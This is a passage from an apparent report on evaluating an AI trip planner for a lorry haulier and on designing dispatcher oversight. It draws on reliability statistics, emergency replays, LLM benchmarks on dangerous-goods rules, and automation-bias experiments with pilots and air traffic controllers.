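If a planner has a probability *p* of giving a hazardous recommendation on any trip, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trips is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small. If *p* is 1 in 2,000, *n* is 5,990 trips.

If a planner completes about 6,000 representative trips without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its hazardous failure rate is below 1 in 2,000 trips. This means that a planner with a rate of 1 in 2,000 or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that a planner that passes has a 95% chance of being safe.

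Suppose that road closures affect 1 trip in 1,000. Only about six of the 6,000 trips would then involve a closure. A planner that ignored one closure in five, but made no other mistakes, would be hazardous on only 1 trip in 5,000. It would meet the overall target and still send 20 of the haulier's lorries a year towards closed roads. It would also have about a 30% chance of completing the 6,000 trips without a failure.

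The haulier therefore has to test closures deliberately. With 100,000 trips a year, it can expect about 100 closures:

| Closure tests, all without failure | Failure rate in closures, at 95% confidence | Hazardous routes a year that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Below 39% | Up to 39 |
| 60 | Below 5% | Up to 5 |
| 300 | Below 1% | Up to 1 |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% | Up to 1 in ten years |

Sixty tests are a good start but weak evidence for a planner that will face a hundred closures a year. If one of the 60 fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 7.7%, and the haulier would need 93 tests in total, with no more than one failure, to bring it back to 5%. The provider will usually fix the fault and run the same 60 tests again. The haulier should ask for new cases instead, because a clean result proves little when the fix was aimed at the old ones.

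The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real closures. Sixty trips during one storm may provide little more evidence than one test. If the team divides 60 tests equally among notices that arrive on time, late, never, in the wrong place or for a road that is actually open, each group has only 12. Even if all 12 tests in a group succeed, they only support a failure rate below 22% for that group, so a planner could still handle late notices poorly.

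Someone also has to judge whether each recommended route was hazardous. They should base that judgement on police reports, weather records and bridge logs that the planner doesn't use, or the test will contain the same mistakes as the planner.

### Replaying past emergencies

A replay puts the planner back into a real storm or fire and compares its recommendations with what people later learned. For the haulier, it would work like this:

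1. The team chooses the emergencies before anyone knows how the planner handles them, and checks that the model did not train on those days.
2. It restores the map and every data feed as they stood at each minute.
3. It asks the planner for routes for the trips the haulier ran that day, and for extra trips with tankers and empty high trailers.
4. It marks each route that would have led into danger, and notes whether the planner gave a warning or no route.

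The second step is the easiest to get wrong. If an officer closes a road at 14:00 and the notice reaches the planner at 14:25, the replay must not include the closure until 14:25. A replay of the Los Angeles fires that used the times when officers closed the roads would make the apps look much better than they were.

Replays of past emergencies are realistic, but there are never enough emergencies to test on, and the archives often have the most gaps on the days that matter most. Testers shouldn't fill in the missing data afterwards, because the AI planner would have had to work without it. A replay also can't show how traffic would have changed if hundreds of drivers had followed the planner's advice.

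### Simulated closures and missing data

Simulations can test AI systems in emergencies that haven't happened yet. *From Optimization to Prediction* (2025) removes two or three road links at random from a model of a city's network, then tests a traffic predictor without retraining it. *UniST-Pred* (2026) compares predicted and actual traffic flows in six road-disruption scenarios and finds that the network-wide averages match closely.

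These are useful tests of traffic prediction, but they are not enough for the haulier. Real closures aren't random, since one storm can shut every exposed bridge in a region at once. Predictions can also be accurate across the network as a whole but far off on the one road a tanker is about to take. And a simulator includes only the hazards its makers thought of. If they left out wind, simulated storms would not reveal that the planner ignores it.

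Testers should simulate missing data as well as road closures. *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (2026) compares several kinds of traffic model at levels of sensor loss from zero to total. The models that were most accurate with full data often deteriorated most sharply, while less accurate ones were more stable. A haulier that picks the planner with the best accuracy on a normal day may therefore get the one that performs worst when a power cut disables sensors. The provider should state how much data the planner can lose before its predictions become unusable.

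### Language models and transport safety rules

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*, Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with 1,678 questions on the rules for carrying dangerous goods by sea. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 95.8% on multiple-choice questions. People who had just studied the material scored an estimated 83.8%.

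The same model did much worse on some of the details that prevent fires. It gave the correct stowage code, which may require keeping goods away from heat or the crew's quarters, only 51.5% of the time. When asked which section of the rules contained an answer, it scored 36.8%. This weakens the popular safeguard of asking the model for its source and looking it up.

Specialist training did not guarantee good performance either. LLaMarine, a model adapted to maritime rules, scored 35.7% on the multiple-choice questions, slightly below an ordinary model from the same family.

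These results need some caution. Most of the researchers work for NCB Hazcheck, which sells training in these rules. The models had no web search in the main test, and each answered every question only once. They were tested in April and May 2026, so newer models may do better. The next edition of the rules takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the current one remains valid for a year after that, so a test must specify which edition it uses.

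*Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) provides 300 multiple-choice questions on aviation ground operations and regulations. Brooker and Hughes recommend tests like this before companies use AI for work that isn't safety-critical. Limiting the recommendation to such work is sensible, because even a perfect score on 300 representative questions would only support the claim that the error rate is below 1%.

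Multiple-choice tests also miss a common problem with real questions, because an examiner normally includes every condition needed for the answer and a dispatcher may not, as with the question about petrol in a category D tunnel. *TRIP-Evaluate* (2026), another set of transport tests, counts omitted boundary conditions among the most serious failures, along with misapplied regulations and unsupported recommendations. The haulier should test incomplete questions too, and count a request for the missing detail as the correct answer.

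### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Software can compare each trip with the training data and flag trips that differ too much, a technique known as *out-of-distribution detection*. A simple detector measures how far a new trip's inputs are from those of the most similar past trips. The planner flags the trip if this distance exceeds a limit the provider has chosen.

Suppose the provider sets the limit so that the detector flags 1% of ordinary trips, and at that limit it catches 60 of the year's 100 closures. The dispatchers would get about 1,000 false flags a year, or four a day, and only about one flag in 18 would be for a closure. They could manage that many, but they may start dismissing flags because most would be false alarms.

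A detector that checks each input separately would probably have found nothing wrong on the day of the viaduct accident. Light traffic is common in the early morning, but it was unusual at two o'clock on a weekday, so the detector has to check inputs together. Han and colleagues do something similar by comparing current traffic with its historical median. When traffic is abnormal, their model gives more weight to current conditions and less to history.

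Even a good detector of unfamiliar conditions can't react to wind, because wind isn't one of the planner's inputs. The detector may also flag a public holiday simply because it is unusual, while missing a dangerous low bridge that the planner has handled many times.

### Calibrated uncertainty

A planner can predict a range of travel times, such as 62 to 80 minutes for the viaduct, instead of a single figure. The planner is *calibrated* if about 90% of trips fall inside its 90% ranges. The provider can check this by comparing the predicted ranges with the actual times of past trips it set aside for testing, and can widen the ranges if too many trips fall outside them.

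Like average accuracy, an overall calibration figure can hide poor performance in rare conditions. If 2.6% of trips are abnormal, as in the Florida data, the ranges could cover 91.5% of normal trips and only 35% of abnormal ones, and still cover 90% overall. The haulier should ask for separate results for storms, closures and missing data.

A range of minutes also doesn't measure the risk that a trailer fails to complete the crossing, even if the planner is right that successful crossings take about 70 minutes. Language models are even harder to calibrate because, as Thomas and colleagues point out, they have no reliable internal signal of their own uncertainty.

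### Withholding advice

The haulier's planner already gives no route when a required feed is missing or out of date, or when a trip breaks a limit the software enforces. The haulier could extend this rule to trips with unfamiliar inputs or too wide a range of arrival times. The screen should then show the reason instead of a route, because a busy dispatcher may accept a route even when there is a warning beside it.

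The haulier should test this rule like any other part of the planner. The provider has to report the shares of both hazardous and safe routes that the rule withholds, because a planner that refused every trip would pass every closure test. A stricter limit usually raises both shares. A hazardous trip can also trigger none of these conditions, for example if a bridge closes without notice on a calm day with normal traffic.

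Withholding recommendations can also create danger, because dispatchers may have to plan many trips by hand at once. At the haulier's usual pace, two dispatchers together handle about 57 trips an hour. If the planner withholds recommendations for 20% of these in a storm, and planning each one by hand takes ten minutes, those trips would take 114 of the dispatchers' 120 minutes, leaving almost no time for the other 46. Before relying on the rule, the haulier should therefore work out how many trips the dispatchers can plan by hand in an hour. When more trips than that need planning by hand, it should keep the extra lorries in the yard until someone has time to check their routes.

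## How far people rely on recommendations, and which errors they miss

The event tree assumed that the haulier's dispatchers miss 30% of hazardous routes. Since the 1990s, psychologists have run experiments on how often people miss such errors, mostly with students, pilots and air traffic controllers. In the older experiments, researchers deliberately gave people wrong advice. Many of the recent ones with AI measure whether people like and accept the advice, which is much weaker evidence about safety.

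### Students in a simulated flight task

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Each of the 80 students who took part used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button when the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge went into the red. There were 100 of these events over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

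Half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events, and for another six it gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or map. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

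On average, the students thought the aid was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They didn't check it even though they underestimated its accuracy, so excessive trust doesn't explain these results. A dispatcher who claims not to trust the planner may therefore still depend on it heavily.

Overall, students with the aid did better, handling 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for the others. They handled about 11 more events correctly where the aid was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. The net result is good if all events matter equally, but very bad if the six additional errors involve closed bridges.

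Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about cockpit design, although the participants were students, not pilots. They had ten minutes of practice and nothing at stake, so their error rates of 41% and 65% shouldn't be quoted as rates for professionals.

### Professional pilots and air traffic controllers

In a separate experiment in *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues did test professional pilots, whose aircraft had computer screens in place of most of the old dials. In the simulated flights, the pilots could make both omission and commission errors.

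The researchers also made some pilots more accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may make people careful, or careful people may feel more responsible. Either way, reminding dispatchers by email that they are responsible for every route probably won't have much effect.

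Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. After an accident, a dispatcher could sincerely but wrongly report that the screen had shown an open bridge, so investigators need a record of what it displayed.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers with an aid that detected conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to come too close to each other. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower workload. In a second experiment, with an inaccurate aid, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. Experts can therefore miss what a computer misses, but this result concerns only one conflict, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

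Imperfect advice can still be useful. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* compared reliable advice, unreliable advice and manual control among 24 participants. The advice improved performance and reduced workload. This is consistent with Metzger and Parasuraman, because an aid can help overall and still make people worse at catching its errors.

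### Recent studies with air traffic controllers

MAHALO, a European research project, investigated whether controllers respond better to advice that matches their own style. An earlier project gave some reason to expect this, as 16 controllers who unknowingly received replays of their own past solutions accepted them more often and more quickly than other advice.

In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report the MAHALO results for 32 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Weeks later, they received advice based on their own habits, the group's habits or a calculation of the best solution.

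The results were inconsistent. In one Swedish scenario, controllers usually accepted the personal advice unchanged and adjusted the calculated advice, but in one Italian scenario they did the reverse. Their response seemed to depend most on whether the advice kept the aircraft as far apart as they liked.

The researchers measured acceptance, response times and the distance between aircraft, but they didn't test deliberately wrong advice. The controllers also saw the same two conflicts nine times each, and those in Italy could change the advice but had no button to reject it. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether controllers catch errors. Advice that copies a controller's style might make errors harder to catch, because it could also copy the controller's blind spots.

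In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues studied explanations with 11 experienced people, mostly instructors, and 10 students close to finishing their training. The computer presented its solution to each conflict in one of three ways. The plain version showed only the solution, the heat map added safe areas in green and dangerous areas in red, and the storyboard showed the steps and an alternative.

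All 11 experienced participants preferred the plain version, mainly because it let them decide faster. The students trusted the advice more and were more likely to doubt their own solution when it differed from the computer's. The researchers collected ratings and asked whether participants agreed with the advice, but didn't report how many errors people caught.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) used brain signals to measure workload and found that the heat map reduced it and made people more willing to use the tool. This doesn't appear to be independent evidence, because the number, ages and jobs of the participants match those in the earlier paper.

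The two papers also disagree. On the two questions that Cartocci and colleagues used to measure willingness, Hurter and colleagues reported scores that average 3.5 out of 5 for the plain version and about 2.5 for the heat map. Until someone explains the difference, neither paper is a good reason to buy software with explanations. Lower workload could also mean either that people find checking easier or that they do less of it.

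A trial in another European project, JARVIS, involved eight controllers with over ten years' experience. It compared a conflict detector alone with the same detector plus advice, either from an AI trained on controllers' decisions or from a method based on expert judgement. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* reported that it was too early to give results.

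| Study | Participants | What it measured | Was the advice ever wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 80 students | Errors, overall performance and perceived workload | Yes, on 12 of 100 events |
| Mosier and colleagues | Professional pilots | Errors and checking | Yes |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | Experienced controllers | Conflicts detected and workload | Yes, in the second experiment |
| Westin and colleagues | 32 controllers | Acceptance, speed, workload and distance between aircraft | Not deliberately |
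| Hurter and colleagues | 11 experienced people and 10 students | Ratings, agreement and brain signals | Not deliberately |
| Cartocci and colleagues | Apparently the same 21 people | Brain signals and ratings | Not deliberately |
| JARVIS, reported by Unmanned Airspace | 8 controllers | No results when announced | No deliberate errors described |

Evidence from other kinds of transport is more limited. *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) studies ambulance dispatchers, whose work resembles the haulier's more than a controller's does. It concludes that transparency and trust are critical when a system assigns vehicles automatically. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* describes a European project on AI for railways, air traffic and power grids. By September 2025, the project had written protocols for measuring operators' trust and workload, but its progress report gave no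 results from operators.

How well people respond to good advice doesn't show how they will respond to bad advice. According to Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), researchers recommend testing the algorithm and its users together, including cases where the algorithm's performance is good, mediocre and poor.

### Why people follow wrong advice

A long run of correct advice makes checks seem pointless. If one route in 2,000 is hazardous and a check takes a minute, a dispatcher has to check for about 33 hours to find one. A trailer sent down a hazardous route without a check will often arrive safely, so the dispatcher learns to keep skipping them.

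In experiments with lay users for a doctoral thesis, Zhang found that people were especially likely to over-rely on AI when decisions were hard and after repeated use. The tasks were simple and controllable, so the size of the effect may not carry over to transport. But both conditions are common in dispatch work, where storms make decisions harder.

High workload and time pressure make recommendations harder to check. Zieger and Richta (2025) explain in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* that the German railway's assistant is meant to help particularly in stressful situations with many conflicts between trains. This is sensible, but it means dispatchers will use the advice most when they have the least time to question it. Some controllers in Hurter and colleagues' study said they would be more willing to accept advice when they were busy.

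In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid didn't find the task easier or follow the target any better. An AI system therefore may not give a company's staff more time for checking.

People may also notice contrary evidence and still follow the computer. Skitka's report distinguishes this from failing to look, and the two problems need different solutions. If a dispatcher never looks for wind warnings, putting the gust speed on the screen may help. If the dispatcher sees 70 km/h and assumes that the planner accounts for it, the screen also needs to show that the planner doesn't use wind data.

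Fear of blame can discourage people from overriding the planner. If a dispatcher rejects the viaduct and the trailer arrives 25 minutes late, the manager sees the delay but not the accident that the dispatcher may have prevented. If the dispatcher accepts the viaduct and something goes wrong, the dispatcher can point out that the computer recommended it. A company adds to this pressure if it asks dispatchers to justify every rejection but never an acceptance.

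### When explanations help

Suppose the planner had displayed an explanation that traffic on the viaduct was light and the route was 25 minutes faster than the inland road. Both statements would have been true, and the dispatcher would probably have approved the route with more confidence. An explanation can make wrong advice more convincing because it usually comes from the same data as the advice and leaves out the same things.

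An explanation can make the system seem more competent and give dispatchers a reason they can repeat to the manager. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues designed an online experiment with 200 people to test whether explanations increase harmful reliance as well as useful reliance. Zhang describes the research results on explaining AI recommendations as mixed so far.

In the MAHALO study, more detailed explanations didn't make controllers accept more advice, and the trend was slightly toward accepting less. The explanations showed how far apart the advice would keep the aircraft, so controllers could compare that distance with their own preference. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, controllers whose preference was close to the advice typically left the distance unchanged, while the others typically changed it by about 2.6 nautical miles. Westin and colleagues conclude that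 explanations should be designed to promote understanding, which may lead people to disagree with the advice. However, the controllers were disagreeing about a preference rather than correcting a dangerous error.

An explanation is useful to the haulier if it would be different when the route is dangerous. "Fastest route in current traffic" would be the same on a calm day and in a storm. If the explanation is "Closures updated 40 minutes ago; wind not considered", the dispatcher knows what to check.

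Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, interviewed eight air traffic controllers. All eight wanted explanations for writing reports, and seven wanted them for justifying a decision to a supervisor. They were less interested when they already agreed with the AI. Skipping the explanation in those cases saves time, but it also makes controllers unlikely to look at it when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

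Participants in Hurter and colleagues' study thought detailed explanations suited training and planning better than live control. Most truck dispatching is closer to planning, so the haulier's dispatchers may benefit more from them than controllers do, provided they have more than two minutes per trip.

User ratings and response speed are poor substitutes for measuring safety when choosing between displays. Lyu, Borst and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Visualization Choices Affect Human Decision-Making?*, compared two displays for avoiding conflicts between aircraft. Controllers' actions varied more when they used the display that users rated higher. The other display led to faster responses and fewer commands, but also to smaller safety margins, particularly in light traffic.

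Another option is to change when the computer helps. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, 2024) argues that many AI systems deliver a finished answer but don't support the rest of the decision process. The study compared such recommendations with continuous support, with 32 professional pilots choosing where to divert a flight. At the haulier, continuous support could mean showing closures, wind and bridge heights while the dispatcher is still comparing roads. The dispatcher would then have seen the gusts before seeing a recommendation to use the viaduct.

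### When people ignore good advice

People can also rely on a system too little. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that people often worsen the results of an AI that is more accurate than they are. To improve those results, a person would have to know when the AI is wrong, and most systems give little indication of that.

The haulier's figures show how this could happen. Suppose the dispatchers reject 1,000 routes a year, including 35 of the 50 hazardous ones. If they replace more than about 3.6% of the other 965, which were safe, with hazardous routes, they add more hazardous routes than they remove. A dispatcher who distrusts the planner could easily do this by sending trailers down a familiar road with a low bridge.

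A low acceptance rate doesn't prove under-reliance unless the rejected advice is known to be good. In *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025), professional controllers decided which flights to hand over to automation and mostly ignored the computer's suggestions. They may have been right, because the suggestions came from rather simple rules, and de Rooij later developed better-informed ones.

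False alarms are a common reason people ignore recommendations. In the earlier example of a detector for unfamiliar trips, a dispatcher who dismissed every flag would be right 17 times out of 18 but would ignore every closure the detector found. Mistakes soon after launch can also do lasting damage to trust. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, cite research in which early errors made people sceptical of later advice.

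Even good advice can slow a person down when it differs from what they had planned. Controllers told Hurter and colleagues that such advice made them think twice or doubt their own solution, and some worried about falling behind the traffic. Dispatchers usually have time for this, but controllers may not.

### Do people lose their skills?

The haulier's fallback depends on dispatchers who can plan trips by hand, and during a storm they may have to plan dozens. If the planner does all the routing in good weather, the dispatchers will get most of their practice on the most dangerous days.

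Pilots' manual flying skills can fade when they rarely use them, and researchers suspect that mental skills such as calculating, diagnosing a problem and predicting what will happen next may fade too. Dispatchers might first lose local knowledge, such as which bridge closes earliest in a west wind, and new dispatchers might never acquire it.

There is some evidence of over-reliance among air traffic controllers. Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers in several countries for a doctorate in aviation law. Writing for allAfrica in August 2026, Hendrikse reports that the findings also included complacency and declining manual skills. The controllers said they didn't trust AI to do their work, yet none of them knew how their own operations already used it.

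This survey did not test skill, and people may notice that they practise less and assume that they have got worse. Hendrikse also mentions a 69% rise in South African general aviation accidents in 2021–22, but flying was then recovering from the pandemic, so the rise is weak evidence about the effects of automation. Hendrikse doesn't blame the technology alone.

A little evidence also points the other way. Wang and Baiocchi describe a field experiment in which a judge received an algorithm's advice on some pretrial release decisions. The researchers found no sign that the advice affected the judge's later decisions, although their test may have been too weak to detect an effect. People can also learn from AI, and six of the eight controllers interviewed by Fennedy and colleagues wanted explanations for that purpose. But two participants in Hurter and colleagues' study warned that trainees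 who use such tools too early could copy the computer before developing their own strategies.

Loss of skill seems likely enough to guard against, especially since some regular manual planning would be a small burden on the haulier. But it is unclear how fast a truck dispatcher's skills decline.

### From the simulator to the dispatch desk

Most experiments are too short to show how people's behaviour changes with use. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with this. They recommend measuring four effects, which are easiest to understand with an example. Suppose the number of hazardous trips that dispatchers send out, expressed as a yearly rate, is:

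- 20 if they have never used the planner;
- 8 on the first day they use it;
- 15 after they have used it for a year;
- 26 if the haulier then takes it away.

The *immediate effect* is 8 − 20 = −12 trips. The *habituation effect*, which comes from getting used to the advice, is 15 − 8 = +7. These add up to a *global effect* of −5. The *skilling effect* is 26 − 20 = +6, so the dispatchers have become worse at working alone. It would be negative if they had learned from the planner. A one-day trial would show only the improvement of 12 trips.

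Wang and Baiocchi propose separating these effects with an experiment in which some people always have the advice, some never do, and others start or stop receiving it at different times. A large carrier or a railway might be able to run such an experiment, but a company with two dispatchers can't.

Small samples can also hide a high miss rate. If eight controllers each face one dangerous recommendation and all of them catch it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. If 32 controllers all caught it, the limit would be about 9%. Giving each person more recommendations helps less than adding people, because someone who misses one error may well miss the next for the same reason.

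Errors are also far more frequent in simulators than in real work. Skitka's aid was wrong on 12% of events, while the haulier's planner is hazardous on 0.05% of trips. Participants may also suspect that something will go wrong. Both differences suggest that people would miss more errors in daily work. But professionals have more at stake than students, know their roads, and can phone a colleague. It is hard to say whether these advantages outweigh the other two differences.

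The experiments give good reason to believe that over-reliance affects professionals as well as novices, but they don't provide a miss rate for truck dispatchers. If the haulier's dispatchers followed hazardous advice as often as Skitka's students did, the event tree with the shared map error would give 0.78 dangerous trips a year instead of 0.36. Until the haulier has measured its own dispatchers, it should plan for at least 0.78.

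## Designing the oversight procedure

The haulier's dispatchers need a procedure that shows them the danger, gives them time to examine it and makes it easy to refuse a route, because asking them to be more careful won't be enough to keep the lorries safe. To write this procedure, the haulier has to decide who oversees the planner and when, what information and how much time they get, and what authority they have to refuse a route.

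### The five choices

Specific people must be responsible for oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a multidisciplinary framework, describes at least three layers of oversight. People in the real-time layer deal with single outputs, people in the systemic layer look for patterns and improve the system, and people in the compliance layer enforce regulations and contracts. The haulier's dispatchers work in the real-time layer. If nobody works in the systemic layer, a dispatcher may keep refusing routes under the same low bridge without anyone correcting the map. The haulier therefore needs a safety manager who reads the refusals each week, as well as a supervisor the dispatchers can reach at any time.

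The intended-use statement requires the dispatcher to decide within the 30 minutes before the lorry leaves. Some systems instead act first and let a person object. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital assistant called CODA with three modes. It can inform the controller, recommend an action and wait for confirmation, or start the action and let the controller veto it. A veto saves time, but a controller who is busy elsewhere approves the action by doing nothing. CODA's designers limit it to supporting tasks and leave the controller to keep aircraft apart; a veto would be as unsuitable for tanker routes as for that job.

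Gaube and colleagues point out that information has to be available, and that the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Adding the missing wind speed to the dispatcher's screen as "55 km/h" in small grey type would make it available, but a busy dispatcher might not notice it or know what it meant. The figure should stand out and appear next to the 50 km/h limit for an empty high trailer.

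The time dispatchers can spend checking each trip depends on how many trips need a thorough check, so the haulier has to work out a time budget before it promises anyone that its dispatchers check the routes.

A dispatcher should be able to refuse any route without asking permission, and managers shouldn't count the delay against the dispatcher. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Releasing a trip that a safety rule has blocked should be much harder. A supervisor should first have to show that the data behind the block was wrong.

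### Four ways to check recommendations

The simplest arrangement is for a dispatcher to approve every recommendation. The dispatcher may then notice a problem that no rule covers, such as a road that floods after heavy rain. But because nearly all the routes are fine, the dispatcher soon starts approving them out of habit.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds an answer. The participants often tried to check every grade, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on the AI's known weaknesses and on borderline cases. These workshops were about grading and recorded how people felt about the work rather than how many errors they caught, but a dispatcher with a queue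 of routes to check is in much the same position.

Another option is for the dispatcher to review only the trips that a set of rules flags. This leaves them time to examine the trips most likely to be dangerous. But nobody reviews the rest, so a trip with a hazard that the rules don't cover goes straight to the driver. The haulier's intended-use statement prohibits this automatic approval.

A dispatcher can also choose a route before seeing the planner's. This makes the comparison more independent, because the dispatcher hasn't seen a plausible answer, and it keeps planning skills in use. But it takes a long time, and a dispatcher who then sees a different route may abandon their own. A quicker option is to write down only the hazards, such as closed bridges and strong wind, before opening the recommendation.

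Having a second person check a route helps little if that person relies on the first. If the first dispatcher misses 15 of the year's 50 hazardous routes, a colleague who works independently and also misses 30% would let through 4.5 of those 15 on average, while one who assumes the first dispatcher was careful, and so misses 80%, would let through 12. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hypothetical hiring system with two official overseers, they found a similar risk that each could leave the responsibility to the other.

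Giving the two people different tasks is better. Hunger and Materne (2025) explain in *The Impact of Single Controller Operation vs. Dual-Operator Setups on Workload* that European air traffic control usually divides the work this way. One controller instructs the pilots, while the other coordinates with neighbouring units. At the haulier, one dispatcher could check wind and closures for all the doubtful trips while the other checked heights and cargo.

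### The time budget

The two dispatchers have 840 minutes a day for 400 recommendations, or 2.1 minutes each. Suppose that a full check, in which the dispatcher compares the route with outside sources, takes six minutes, and that planning a route by hand takes ten. The arrangements then need very different amounts of time:

| Arrangement | Minutes a day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full check of all 400 trips | 2,400 | Needs almost six dispatchers |
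| Quick approval of all 400 | 840 | Becomes a habit |
| Full check of 40 exceptions only | 240 | Nobody sees the other 360 |
| 40 routes planned by hand before seeing the advice | 400, plus time to compare | Leaves little time for the rest |
| Full check of 40 exceptions by two people | 480 | Each may rely on the other |

The haulier does best by combining full checks of some trips with shorter checks of the rest. If rules pick out 40 doubtful trips for a full check, those checks take 240 minutes, which leaves 600 minutes for the other 360 trips, or about 1.7 minutes each. Compared with an equal split of the time, each ordinary trip loses less than half a minute and each doubtful one gains almost four minutes.

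The 1.7 minutes is optimistic, because dispatchers also answer the phone. If calls and other interruptions take up a combined two hours of the dispatchers' time each day, 1.3 minutes remain. A second full check of the 40 trips would take another 240 minutes and reduce this to 40 seconds. The haulier should therefore reserve second checks for the few trips where a mistake would do the most harm, such as a loaded petrol tanker that has to use a long tunnel.

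The number of exceptions also won't stay at 40. If the haulier wants at least one minute for every ordinary trip, the dispatchers can do at most 88 full checks a day, even before allowing time for phone calls. In a storm, the rules might pick out 120 trips. Checking these fully would take 720 minutes and leave 26 seconds for each of the other 280.

Daily totals don't show how busy the worst hours are. If 20 of the usual 57 trips in an hour need a full check, those checks take up all 120 minutes that the two dispatchers have between them. To keep one minute for each ordinary trip, the dispatchers could release only about 43 trips, and the other 14 lorries would have to wait. The haulier should write this limit into the procedure, because a dispatcher with drivers waiting at the gate is unlikely to set one.

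### A rule check built from separate data

To avoid the shared errors that weakened the check in the event tree, the haulier builds the rules that pick out the 40 trips from data that the planner doesn't use, such as:

| Rule | Separate source | Block the route if | Require a full check if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge height | Clearances from road and rail authorities; trailer height from the depot gauge | The gap is under 10 cm | The gap is under 30 cm |
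| Tunnel ban | The safety adviser's table of tunnel categories; UN number and vehicle type from the loading papers | The tunnel is closed to that load | The route uses any tunnel with dangerous goods |
| Driving hours | The recording device in the cab | The driver would exceed the daily limit | Less than 30 minutes would remain |
| Closure and wind | Notices from bridge operators; the weather service | The road is closed to that vehicle or gusts exceed its limit | Gusts are within 10 km/h of the limit |

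The program applies the rules in a fixed order. Any block stops the route. Otherwise, the trip goes to a full check if a rule raises a doubt or a value is missing. Only a trip with complete data and no doubts goes to the quick check. For example, a dispatcher has to look at a trip that takes a 4.72-metre trailer under a 4.90-metre bridge, because the gap is 18 centimetres. The dispatcher also has to look if the clearance is missing, since a missing number is no evidence that the bridge is high enough.

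To keep its checks independent, the program should take only the route's coordinates from the planner and find the bridges itself. If it relied on the planner's list of bridges, it would miss any that the planner's map leaves out. The rule for driving hours should likewise use its own cautious estimate of travel time, because the planner's may be too short. At an assumed 70 km/h, a 280-kilometre trip takes four hours. A driver who has already driven for 40 minutes would then go ten minutes past the point where EU rules require a break, and there are limits on where a tanker can park.

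Where two roads cross, coordinates may also cause the program to confuse a bridge that carries the lorry with one that the lorry passes under. Ten such false alarms would take an hour of the dispatchers' day. The team has to correct them one by one, because lowering the height margin to remove them would also hide real dangers.

If the rules catch 95% of hazardous routes, as the event tree assumed, about 47 of the year's 50 will be among the 10,000 trips that the program blocks or sends to a full check, or roughly one in 210. Two or three will be among the other 90,000, or one in 36,000. Asking dispatchers to hunt for hazards that rare in 1.7 minutes makes little sense. They should instead use the quick check for things the rules don't cover, such as whether the route looks odd for that customer or the driver sounded ill on the phone. A full check of five unflagged trips a day, chosen at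 random, would take half an hour and could reveal a gap in the rules.

### The procedure for a safety-critical recommendation

For each trip that needs a full check, the dispatcher follows these steps. The first four take the six minutes.

1. Confirm the conditions (one minute). Check that the vehicle, cargo and weather are within the planner's limits and that every data feed is current. If not, go to step 6.
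2. Read the independent sources (two minutes). Before opening the route, look up closures and wind, and write down any road that this vehicle can't use today.
3. Compare (two minutes). Follow the route from start to finish against those notes and the results of the rule check.
4. Accept or refuse, with a reason (one minute). After a refusal, ask the planner for another route or change this one, run the rule check again and return to step 3.
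5. Escalate. If two sources disagree or the six minutes weren't enough, call the supervisor. The lorry stays in the yard.
6. Go to fallback. Plan the route by hand from the official lists and run the rule check on it, or hold the trip until someone has time.

The dispatcher gives a reason for accepting a route as well as for refusing one, so that accepting isn't easier. Dispatchers would soon tick a box without thinking, so it is better to ask for a fact they have to look up, such as the current gust speed.

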